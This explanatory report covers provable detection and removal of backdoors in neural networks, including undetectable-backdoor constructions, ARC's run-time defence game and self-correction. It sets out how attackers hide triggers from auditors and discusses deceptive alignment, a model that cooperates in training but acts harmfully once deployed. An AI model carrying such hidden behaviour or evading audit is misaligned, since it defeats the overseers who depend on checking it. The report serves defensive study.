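# Provable detection of planted backdoors and hidden behaviour in neural networks

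## What it means to detect a backdoor provably

A backdoor in a neural network is a planted change that makes the network misbehave on inputs carrying a secret trigger and behave normally on all others. The attacker plants the backdoor, and the defender tries to detect or neutralise it. Most work on backdoors is empirical. One group publishes an attack, another publishes a detector that catches it, and a third publishes an attack that the detector misses. Research on provable detection instead aims for either a guarantee that a stated test catches every backdoor of a stated kind, or a proof that no feasible test could.

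*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. Snoogle delivers a working classifier but keeps a secret recipe for slightly altering any application, such as by changing the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier always approves it. Snoogle can then sell this to customers as a "profile-cleaning" service.

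The bank's obvious check is to run the classifier on applications not used in training and count the mistakes. This measures average accuracy, which rare inputs barely affect. If one ordinary application in a billion happens to carry the trigger, a test on 10,000 applications has about one chance in 100,000 of including one, and the bank would need to test about 700 million for a 50% chance. This rarity doesn't hinder Snoogle, because its customers submit triggered applications on purpose.

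The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, has made backdoors one of the problems it wants outside researchers to solve. Its Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend, opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total had reached £27 million by the time the first 60 grants went out, in February 2026. (Goldwasser sits on the project's advisory board, according to the UK government.) One part of the fund's research agenda, AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, lists six questions about backdoors. In plain words:

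1. Can anyone improve on the existing formal definitions of what it means to defend against a backdoor?
2. When is defence possible at all?
3. Does further training remove a backdoor?
4. What other methods could work?
5. Is there a natural class of functions for which a fast test can catch triggered inputs, even though no fast algorithm can learn the class from examples?
6. Goldwasser and colleagues hide one of their backdoors in a network built on cosine functions, and the hiding depends on the cosine's periodicity. Is there a more general method that needs less special structure?

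Questions 5 and 6 are narrow enough that a single construction could settle either one. The others are closer to research programmes.

AISI's main stated concern is an AI system that behaves as desired throughout training and evaluation and then acts harmfully under conditions that arise only in deployment. This can happen even if nobody planted a backdoor. One version is usually called deceptive alignment, in which a system performs well in training because it has worked out that it is in training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of such problems, treats this as a special kind of backdoor. In ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the clean model corresponds to a model that cooperates everywhere, and the backdoored model to one that cooperates unless there are clues that it has left its training environment. The trigger corresponds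 to an input that contains such clues.

Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on ARC's work, compares deceptive alignment to a backdoor because standard training methods offer little guarantee about worst-case behaviour. Methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are good at improving average behaviour on the kinds of input used in training. The bank faces the same problem. Modelling the training process as an attacker is deliberately pessimistic, and it is imperfect because ordinary training has no attacker.

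### Three meanings of "detect"

The bank could ask an auditor three quite different questions, and the literature uses the words "detection" and "defence" for all of them.

The bank could give a defender only the classifier and ask whether Snoogle has tampered with it. ARC calls this static detection, because the defender must judge the model without seeing a suspicious input. Alternatively, the bank could wait until an application arrives and ask whether it triggers a backdoor in the classifier. The defender then judges the model and input together at run time, and can decline to act on the output if the pair looks suspicious.

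The bank could instead ask for the trigger rule, the condition that separates triggered applications from ordinary ones. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls this rule the verifier and argues that a serious defence has to recover it. The defender can block a trigger that is one fixed word, but if the trigger is a writing style or a sentence pattern, the attacker can produce a new one each time the defender blocks one.

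A proof about one of these tasks need not hold for another. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that static detection is infeasible for certain networks. For that reason, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues turned to run-time detection in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), the paper behind ARC's analogy. Solving the static task doesn't solve the run-time one either. If a whistleblower at Snoogle told the bank that the classifier has a backdoor, the bank would still not know which of tomorrow's applications carry the trigger.

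Kaneko states that results about recovering the rule do not cover establishing that a backdoor exists, producing a single working trigger, or removing the bad behaviour without identifying the rule. These results also assume that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor of a newly delivered model does not have. Removing the behaviour is a separate aim. This report calls this mitigation, which means neutralising a possible backdoor without first establishing that one exists.

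### Access, indistinguishability and the clean reference

What a defender can prove depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the defender can only submit inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the defender has the model's full description, including its weights. Elsewhere in the security literature these terms often describe the attacker's access, but here they always refer to the defender's. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a form of access weaker than both, in which the defender sees only averages over the data, such as the error rate. The bank's accuracy check gives it only this kind of access.

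It depends, too, on how much the defender can compute. Training involves random choices, so an honest training procedure yields a distribution over models, and an attacker's procedure yields another. Let a test A read a model and output 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The advantage of A is the gap between how often it raises the alarm in the two cases:

| Pr(A = 1 on an honest model) − Pr(A = 1 on a backdoored model) |

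The two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every test that runs in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size, has only a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below every inverse power of n (1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on) as n grows, where n is a security parameter that sets the size of the problem. For example, 1/n³ is not negligible, but 2⁻ⁿ is, and at n = 100 it is already about 10⁻³⁰.

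Guarantees of this sort usually assume that some mathematical problem is hard to solve quickly, so a defender with unlimited time might still succeed. Statistical closeness limits even that defender. It is measured by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which bounds the advantage of any test, whatever its computing power. If the distance is 0.01 and the defender is equally likely to face a clean or a backdoored model, the best possible test is right 50.5% of the time. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove this kind of closeness for one family of deep networks, even when the defender has white-box access.

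The statistical guarantee covers every test, including slow ones that the computational guarantee leaves out, but it is not strictly stronger because it allows more slack. The bound that Bogdanov and colleagues prove on the distance shrinks roughly with the square root of a ratio between the output and input sizes of the network's first layer. This bound can be small without being negligible in the cryptographic sense, whereas the computational definition allows almost no slack.

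Both notions compare two distributions, so neither is well defined until the clean distribution is specified. Goldwasser and colleagues define an undetectable backdoor relative to a particular honest training algorithm. If that algorithm yields accurate classifiers, the backdoored ones must also be accurate, or an accuracy check would tell them apart. The same backdoored network can be undetectable against one reference and obvious against another. For example, a network containing a scrambled, unreadable circuit would stand out among ordinary networks, but not among networks that all contain one. Bogdanov and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier construction that relies on program obfuscation, because even its honest models have to include obfuscated circuits.

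The reference is hardest to supply for pre-trained models, where it matters most. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues concern single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, which gives the defender a natural null hypothesis to test against. A pre-trained model has one fixed set of weights, and nobody can write down the distribution they came from. A theorem about random weights therefore does not settle whether an auditor can detect a backdoor in a downloaded language model.

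### ARC's run-time game

ARC's definition of run-time defence uses a different reference, a single clean function that the attacker picks. The definition applies to a class of functions that take n bits as input and return 0 or 1. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a larger model's output can be read one bit at a time. The attacker may alter the function in any way that keeps it within the class, and need not do so by tampering with the training data. Christiano and colleagues set out the rules as follows:

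1. The attacker, who knows the defender's test, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a clean function f from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger t.
3. The attacker sees t and chooses a backdoored function g from the same class. The two functions may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so Pr(g(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for a random input x, but they must disagree on the trigger: g(t) ≠ f(t).
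4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives: either f with a fresh random input, or g with the trigger t. The defender has white-box access to the function, can draw random labelled examples from it, and must accept or reject the pair.

The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one, and also wins if the attacker's g breaks the rules. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some test lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. It is efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time test achieves this whenever ε is below some threshold that shrinks only polynomially in n and 1/δ. Because ε constrains the attacker, a smaller ε makes the defender's job easier.

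A simple example shows why the trigger must be random. Each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, and all inputs are equally likely. If the attacker may choose the trigger, they can pick two inputs a and b at random, let f be the function that outputs 1 only on a, let g be the function that outputs 1 only on b, and declare a to be the trigger. This respects the limits on g, because f and g disagree on the trigger a and on only one other input, b, out of 2ⁿ inputs in total.

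The clean pair then consists of a function that singles out one random input, together with an unrelated random input. The backdoored pair has the same form, with b as the input singled out and a as the unrelated one. Apart from rare coincidences, which a small adjustment handles, the two pairs look exactly the same, so no test can tell them apart better than a coin toss. In effect, the attacker has put the unusual behaviour into the clean function and presented its removal as the backdoor.

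Christiano and colleagues use this class to show that a random trigger is not enough by itself. If the attacker could see t before choosing f, the same trick would work. The attacker must therefore choose f first, before t is drawn, and choose g afterwards. Since f singles out some input a chosen in advance, the random trigger t will almost certainly be a different input. Then f(t) = 0, so g(t) must be 1, and the only function in the class that fits is the one that singles out t. A defender who rejects whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input will nearly always win.

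### VC dimension and PAC learning

That class is about as simple as a class can be, so losing on it would be a bad failure for the defender. The standard measure of how rich a class is, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Take loan rules that approve everyone whose income is above some cut-off. A suitable cut-off can approve or refuse any single applicant, but if two applicants have different incomes, no cut-off approves the poorer one and refuses the richer one, so the VC dimension is 1. Rules that approve incomes between a lower and an upper limit have VC dimension 2. ARC notes that the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters. The VC dimension largely determines how small ε must be for a defender with unlimited computing power to win the game.

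VC dimension comes from learning theory, where it controls how many examples a learner needs. A class of functions is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if an algorithm that sees random labelled examples can produce a rule with an arbitrarily low error rate, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The algorithm must do this for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs. Efficient PAC learning also requires running time polynomial in n and in the inverses of the permitted error rate and failure probability.

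A learner can estimate the cut-off rule from random past decisions by setting its own cut-off at the lowest income that was approved. This estimate is never below the true cut-off. It gives the wrong decision for more than 1% of applicants only if no example fell among the 1% of applicants just above the true cut-off. With 460 examples, the chance of that is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰, slightly under 1%. So 460 examples are enough to be 99% sure of a rule that is 99% accurate, whatever the distribution of incomes.

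If a defender can relearn a function from random examples, the relearned function will probably lack a rare backdoor, so the defender can check a suspicious input by comparing the two functions' answers. For richer classes, though, every known learning method may take far too long, even with plenty of examples. In its fifth question, AISI asks for a natural class like this where the defender can still win quickly without relearning the function.

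## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Most proofs that a backdoor is undetectable are reductions. They show that any fast test for the backdoor could be turned into a fast algorithm for a problem that cryptographers believe has none. If the problem is as hard as they believe, no fast test exists. The value of such a proof depends on the problem and on how closely the backdoored network resembles one that people would train in practice.

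### Backdoors that need a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues build their most general backdoor from digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes another. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

Suppose Snoogle treats most of a loan application as a message and the last digits of its fields as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoored classifier gives whatever answer Snoogle wants. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the original classifier. The two classifiers differ only on validly signed applications, so anyone who could quickly find a difference could also quickly forge a signature. If forgery is infeasible, no feasible number of queries will reveal the backdoor.

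This argument assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. It applies to any classifier, and Snoogle doesn't need the training data. Customers can't copy the trick, because each signature is valid for only one message. Someone who has bought a hundred doctored applications still can't doctor another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

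However, the backdoor is undetectable only to someone with black-box access. A bank that reads the weights may well notice the signature checker, which the construction does not disguise. Even then, the bank cannot feasibly find an application that triggers the backdoor, so static detection may succeed even though searching for a trigger fails. With certain signature schemes, the checker fits into four layers, so adding it to a deeper network does not increase the network's depth.

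### Backdoors hidden in random weights

To hide a backdoor from a defender with white-box access, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to networks whose first layer is random by design. In a method called random Fourier features, the trainer draws the hidden layer's weights from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, leaves them fixed, and trains only the output weights. The classifier's decision is the sign of

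Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

where x is the input, gᵢ is a random weight vector, bᵢ is a random shift and wᵢ is a trained output weight.

The backdoor depends on a secret vector k. The attacker draws the weight vectors gᵢ from a distribution in which every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses the sign of every term and flips the decision. The backdoor works no matter how the output weights are set, even if the method is meant to make the classifier robust.

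To catch the attacker, a defender would have to notice that the weight vectors are not quite Gaussian. The vectors bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of k but look Gaussian in every direction at right angles to it, and the defender doesn't know k. Recognising such a hidden periodic pattern is the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that a fast solution to CLWE would give a fast way to find unusually short vectors in any lattice, a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions. Cryptographers have long relied on this lattice problem being hard. If it is hard, every fast test fails, including the spectral detectors common in empirical work, which look for directions in which data vary unusually.

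For any ε above zero, the attacker can make the backdoor work by altering only about d^ε of the d input coordinates. With a million coordinates and ε = 1/4, that is about 32, ignoring constant factors. But this backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees one application before and after doctoring can subtract the two, recover k and doctor any other application. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

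"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also gives a backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. The attacker plants a direction, involving only a few coordinates, along which the random weights vary slightly more than they should. Moving an input along that direction spreads out the values that reach the ReLUs. Because ReLUs remove only the negative values, the wider spread raises the output. Finding the planted direction is an instance of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). This problem is presumed hard based on another conjecture, that no fast algorithm can find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph (the planted clique problem).

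Both constructions concern networks with an untrained first layer, whereas in practice trainers usually start from random weights and then adjust all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call the result a proof of concept. It still has a general consequence for robustness to adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a classifier gets wrong. If a training method guarantees classifiers with no adversarial examples but has an undetectable backdoor, an attacker can produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no fast check can distinguish it from the robust classifiers.

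### What a certificate of honest training must cover

In the random-weight constructions, the attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Cryptographic techniques let a contractor prove that it carried out a computation correctly, without the client repeating the work. But if the bank demanded such a proof for only the algorithm and the data, Snoogle could supply a valid one for a backdoored classifier. Publishing the random numbers wouldn't help either, because no fast test can distinguish them from honestly generated ones.

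Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The bank can supply the random numbers itself, Snoogle can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly using a protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest. Each remedy would prevent the random-weight backdoors but would not detect one in a finished model.

Producing the proof would take Snoogle considerably more computation than the training itself. The harder problem is that the bank must be able to specify the training in advance. If the bank hired Snoogle for its expertise as well as its computers, it may have no agreed procedure to check the proof against.

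### What the key is worth

An undetectable backdoor matters only if its key gives the attacker some power that others lack. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this by the backdoor's strength, which compares the best adversarial example an outsider can find quickly with the one the key provides. The key helps if the strength is above 1. They report that the random-feature backdoor has a strength below 1, so an outsider can find a better adversarial example without the key, and they credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

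A rough calculation makes this plausible. A step of length 1 in a random direction typically shifts each cosine by about a whole period, enough to scramble the hidden layer, while the hardness result for CLWE requires a key longer than that. The objection is consistent with the proof of undetectability. If no fast algorithm can tell backdoored networks from honest ones, an outsider's attack that works on backdoored networks must work about equally well on honest ones, which means the honest networks were already easy to fool.

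Bogdanov and colleagues then prove that a different backdoor has a key worth having. Their theorem covers networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

- The first layer compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number m, using a Gaussian matrix A that stays fixed during training.
- The later layers together neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, a property called bi-Lipschitz.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

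The secret is a vector z, with every entry +1 or −1, that the attacker's matrix A sends almost to zero. For any input x, A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax, so the first layer gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, and the later layers cannot move those outputs far apart. An outsider who found two inputs with equally close outputs could subtract one input from the other to get another vector that A sends almost to zero. Under standard lattice assumptions, no fast algorithm can find a vector nearly as good as z. The advantage of knowing z grows roughly as 2^(n/m), reduced by a factor for each later layer that distorts distances.

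The argument for undetectability needs no hardness assumption. An honest random matrix of this shape already sends some vectors of +1s and −1s almost to zero, because there are 2ⁿ candidates. The attacker's procedure weights each matrix in exact proportion to how many of these vectors it has. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number varies little from one matrix to the next, so the weighting barely changes the distribution. The total variation distance is of order √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Later training cannot increase this distance, because both kinds of network go through the same procedure after the first layer.

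If a million input numbers are compressed to 100, √(m/n) is 0.01, so, ignoring constants, no test can do much better than a coin toss. The bound is close to the best possible, because simply adding up the squares of all the entries in A nearly reaches it. The honest total averages 100 million, and the backdoored total is lower by about 100, since A has almost nothing left in the direction of z. Chance alone moves the total by about 14,000. A single network therefore provides almost no evidence, but a defender comparing batches of 20,000 independently made networks would see a shift of one standard deviation. If the difference were cryptographically negligible, no feasible number of networks would make it noticeable.

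The guarantee weakens in small networks. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their backdoor on a model for images of clothing that compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers. At that size, √(m/n) is about 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is only about 8 before any reduction, so the theorem gives little assurance. In separate tests on single layers with n = 100 and m = 10, using the key reduced the length of Az to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms reached 0.03. The theorem does not cover collisions that close, and the statistical guarantee no longer holds for them. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that every fast test would still fail, but they have not proved it.

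With the key, Snoogle could take any input and produce a second one that the network treats as almost the same. Unlike the earlier backdoors, this would not let Snoogle turn a refusal of its choice into an approval. It could still do damage where a system has to tell inputs apart, for example by causing false matches.

This theorem partly meets AISI's request for a method that imposes less structure than the cosine networks, since it needs no periodic function and allows many layers. The 2022 ReLU version already avoided cosines, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The new theorem's conditions are demanding, though. Ordinary ReLUs violate the distance condition because they send every negative number to zero, so the network must use "leaky" ReLUs, which only shrink negative numbers. No later layer may compress its input, which excludes a typical classifier that ends in ten category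 scores. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* comes closer to ordinary practice, with a sparse-PCA argument for pre-trained image classifiers, but the general question is still open.

### Backdoors from obfuscation

An attacker who can use program obfuscation depends far less on the network's mathematics. If two programs have the same size and behaviour, an indistinguishability obfuscator can rewrite either one so that no fast test can tell which was the original. In 2024 Kalavasis and co-authors (cited by AISI as Velegkas et al.) used such an obfuscator to extend white-box undetectability to a class of neural networks and to language models.

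Bogdanov and colleagues describe the computational overhead as prohibitive because known obfuscators are far too inefficient. Even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits, so a bank could avoid the problem by refusing any model that has one.

Christiano and colleagues apply obfuscation to ARC's run-time game, where the defender is better placed because it sees a suspicious input along with the function. They prove that if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. The attacker needs to change the function on only one input out of 2ⁿ, and no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

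The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without its key K. The function is also puncturable, which means the attacker can use K to make a reduced key that computes the function everywhere except at one chosen input. The output at that input still looks like a coin toss to someone who holds only the reduced key.

The clean function f is an obfuscated program that computes the pseudorandom function with K. Once the game has drawn the trigger t, the attacker makes the backdoored function g, an obfuscated program that contains the key punctured at t and a stored answer for t, which is wrong. The proof gets from the clean pair to the backdoored pair in three steps:

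1. Start with f and a random input, and replace that input with t. Since t is also a random draw, made after the choice of f, the distribution stays exactly the same.
2. Replace f with an obfuscated program that contains the punctured key and the correct stored answer for t. It behaves like f on every input, so the obfuscator hides the replacement.
3. Change the stored answer from correct to wrong, which gives g. To notice, the defender would need to know the correct answer, and with only the punctured key it looks like a coin toss.

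No fast test can detect any one of these changes, so none can distinguish the first pair from the last. The program in step 2 never appears in the game, but the proof needs it because f and g behave differently at t, and obfuscation alone guarantees nothing about programs that behave differently.

The theorem concerns the worst functions in a very broad class. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but they find it much more plausible that training would produce networks that are obfuscated in the looser sense of being very hard to reverse-engineer.

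The defender's chances also depend on what else they know. A defender who had the original key K would win easily, because they could compute the correct answer for the input and compare it with the function's answer. A developer worried about deceptive alignment has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which might serve a similar purpose. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to see versions of the game in which the defender learns more about how the function was produced.

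### How secure the assumptions are

Several of these proofs depend on lattice problems being hard, but a fast algorithm for those problems would not bring down all of them.

| Claim | What it assumes | If lattice problems became easy |
|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor is black-box undetectable | One-way functions | Stands, with a signature scheme that avoids lattices |
| Random-feature backdoor is white-box undetectable | CLWE, backed by lattice problems | Loses its proof |
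| ReLU backdoor is white-box undetectable | Sparse PCA, backed by planted clique | Stands |
| Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor is statistically undetectable | Nothing unproved | Stands |
| Outsiders cannot match its collisions | Lattice problems | Loses its proof |
| Polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable | One-way functions and obfuscation | Stands, with an obfuscator that avoids lattices |

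Under the 2026 theorem, defenders would still be unable to detect the backdoor, but outsiders might be able to find collisions as good as the attacker's.

In November 2026 Anthropic published AI-generated results on lattice cryptography, including a new quantum attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, reviewed them in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack applies to certain problems on module lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes encryption more efficient, and its running time grows only a little faster than a polynomial. The backdoor proofs rely on lattices without that structure, and Anthropic reported no improved quantum or classical attack on those lattices. Some of its other findings strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, which CIRG counts as meaningful evidence for their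 security.

The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said on 3 December that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards. Those standards use structured lattices, so its statement applies only indirectly to backdoors. The lattice-based backdoor proofs therefore look at least as secure as they did before November.

The other assumptions also have weaknesses. A known search method solves planted clique in slightly more than polynomial time, so a proof that assumes planted clique is hard doesn't protect the attacker from a defender with enough computing time to run that search. Obfuscators that avoid lattices rely on several specific problems all being hard, and some use elliptic-curve techniques that a large quantum computer would break.

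On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The government has not identified the affected systems (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). The signature backdoor needs only one working one-way function, so it could survive the loss of any particular system. Obfuscation is more exposed, because breaking any one of the problems an obfuscator relies on would remove its proof of security.

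## Proofs that some backdoors can be caught or removed

Obfuscation protects an attacker only from defenders with limited computing time. A defender with unlimited time can win ARC's run-time game for any class of functions, as long as the backdoor affects few enough inputs.

### Relearning the function and voting

Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's chance of winning tends to 1 exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. Here ε is the largest fraction of inputs on which the clean and backdoored functions may differ, and d is the VC dimension of the function class.

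The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspicious function, and uses these examples to predict the label of the suspicious input. If the prediction differs from the function's actual label, it counts as a vote for a backdoor. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples and takes the majority vote. The predictions come from a 1994 algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, which is wrong with probability at most d/m when it has m − 1 examples.

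A larger sample makes the prediction more accurate, but it is also more likely to include an input whose label the attacker changed, which could spoil the prediction. Setting the sample size m to about 1/(5ε) keeps the chance of including such an input to one in five. Because each round uses fresh examples, a majority vote over enough rounds makes this source of error negligible. Voting is less effective against the algorithm's ordinary errors, since an input that is hard to predict may be hard in every round.

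Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. Each sample then has about 200,000 examples, and d/m is 0.5%. The proof shows that the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 2d/m, or 1%, for a clean pair and at most 4d/m, or 2%, for a backdoored one. Averaged over the two cases, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time.

If ε is one in a thousand, each sample has only about 200 examples and the guarantee vanishes. The attacker can then limit any defender, whatever method it uses, to a win rate of about 50%. To do this, the attacker takes inputs that the class can label in every possible way, labels them at random, and flips the trigger's label. A random labelling with one label flipped is still random, so the defender has almost no evidence of whether a label was flipped.

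For a network with a VC dimension of a billion, the same 98.5% guarantee would require ε to be at most one in a trillion. The prediction algorithm also takes exponential time, which is a bigger obstacle.

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method that avoids relearning from scratch. The defender picks a random function from the neighbourhood of the suspicious one, favouring closer functions, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. This weakens the guarantee by only a logarithmic factor, and the defender needs to draw only one function. Adding random noise to a neural network's weights might approximate this method. Christiano and colleagues think it is more promising than relearning for catching real backdoors.

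### Defenders with limited time

If a class is efficiently PAC learnable, the defender can make the defence efficient by replacing the slow prediction algorithm with the fast learner and keeping the rest of the method. For example, the bank could defend the income cut-off rule this way.

The converse fails in the random-oracle model, where every program can consult the same enormous table of coin tosses, because a class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues use a class of 2ⁿ functions, each of which reads its answers from a different part of the table. Any two almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs, so no other function in the class is close enough to the clean one for an attacker to use as a backdoored version. The defender therefore wins by accepting every function it is given, but a learner has no fast way to work out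 which of the 2ⁿ functions produced its examples.

That defence is trivial, but it becomes less so if each function can override the table at one input of the attacker's choice. The attacker can then always plant a backdoor, and the defender catches it by checking the function's description for an override at the suspicious input.

Outside the random-oracle model, the table would take exponential space, so nobody could evaluate the functions quickly. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the table if one-way functions exist. A proof would still need to rule out that two different keys produce very similar functions.

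Even if the conjecture were proved, the example would still look contrived. Christiano and colleagues ask whether there is an efficient defence for a more natural candidate, circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth, which compute the same functions as Boolean formulas of polynomial size. No efficient algorithm can learn this class if finding cube roots modulo a product of two large primes is hard, an assumption closely related to the security of RSA encryption. An efficient defence for the class would settle AISI's fifth question, but whether one exists appears to be still open, as does the conjecture.

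### Defence by reading the mechanism

For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that is much faster than learning. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, and each result determines which bit is tested next, until the path reaches a leaf that holds the output. The defender follows the suspicious input's path through the tree and rejects the input if the path is unusually long.

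This works when all inputs are equally likely. A balanced tree with 1,000 leaves has a depth of about 10. In any tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a given leaf at depth 30 or beyond with probability at most 2⁻³⁰. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so fewer than one random input in a million gets that deep, and false alarms are rare.

The backdoored tree g, by contrast, needs a long path. Consider the inputs that reach the same leaf as the trigger in both g and the clean tree f. The two trees disagree on all of these inputs, so they make up at most a fraction ε of the total. Reaching both leaves fixes at most as many bits as the sum of the two leaves' depths. If ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, the depths must therefore add up to at least 60, so at least one of the trees must be at least 30 deep at the trigger. The attacker chose f before the trigger was known, so f is almost certainly shallower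 than 30 there. The long path must therefore be in g, where the defender will notice it.

The test takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and needs no examples, but it depends on the bits being independent. If 30 of them were always equal to one another, half of all inputs could follow a path that tests all 30.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it exploits how a function computes its answer. The relearning method uses only the function's outputs, whereas the depth test uses the path that led to one output.

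Mechanistic defences are harder to design for Boolean formulas, which combine input bits using AND and OR gates. A natural attempt is to look at the values entering each gate and reject the input if some gate receives a combination that random inputs rarely produce. Thomas Read found a backdoor that defeats this test. In a version with four bits, the clean function is "x₃ AND x₄", and the backdoor changes its answer only when the first three bits are 1 and x₄ is 0. The obvious way to write the backdoored function, with multiplication standing for AND, is

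x₁x₂x₃ OR x₃x₄

With n bits, the first term becomes x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁, which equals 1 on only one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹. An OR gate that receives a 1 from this term would expose the trigger. But the attacker can write the same function as

((x₁ OR x₄x₂)x₂ OR x₄x₃)x₃

When the attacker extends this nested form to n bits, every gate still receives every combination of values on at least one-eighth of random inputs, so the trigger doesn't produce an unusual combination at any gate. Rewriting the formula before inspecting it might help the defender, but nobody has turned that idea into a general defence.

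### How far the comparison with deceptive models holds

In ARC's game, the attacker needs a strategy that works for a random trigger. This restriction doesn't apply to a deceptively aligned model, whose harmful behaviour would arise from its architecture and training data. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that the defences would catch such a model.

Relearning looks especially doubtful here, because if ordinary training produced a deceptive model, training a new model on its outputs might produce another. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, because a test that could recognise how a model internally computes whether it is in training might carry over to deceptive models. But they have few examples of such defences, and decision trees are far simpler than neural networks.

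A developer has the advantage of access to the training process, and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests using it to see when a backdoor appears. ARC now describes its work as theoretical research on producing formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. The researcher Or Zamir, who helped develop the 2022 undetectable backdoors, compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that removal without detection is possible for several kinds of task. It uses self-correction, an idea from the 1980s for getting reliable answers from a program that is sometimes wrong.

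Vafa, Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, explain the method for polynomials in modular arithmetic. Suppose a model is supposed to compute xy modulo 101, a polynomial of degree 2, and an attacker has made it give the wrong answer at (7, 5), where the right answer is 35. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a random direction, say (2, 3), and take three steps from (7, 5), which lead to (9, 8), (11, 11) and (13, 14).
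2. Query the model at these three points. If it is right at all of them, the answers are 72, 20 and 81.
3. Work backwards to the starting point. Along any line, the correct answers follow a polynomial of degree at most 2 in the number of steps, so three values determine all the others. The value at step 0 is 3 × 72 − 3 × 20 + 81 = 237, which is 35 modulo 101.

The defender never uses the model's answer at (7, 5). Each queried point, taken alone, is a uniformly random input, even though the attacker chose the starting point. If the model is wrong on one input in 1,000, all three answers are right with probability at least 99.7%, wherever the attacker put the errors. Repeating the procedure in new directions and taking the most common result makes a mistake even less likely.

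The defender needs to know only one thing about the model, that it is accurate on average. The bank can establish this with its accuracy check, even though that check was no use for finding a backdoor.

The argument also works only if the correct answers, or "ground truth", have a suitable structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cover two families of ground truth, both with uniformly distributed inputs.

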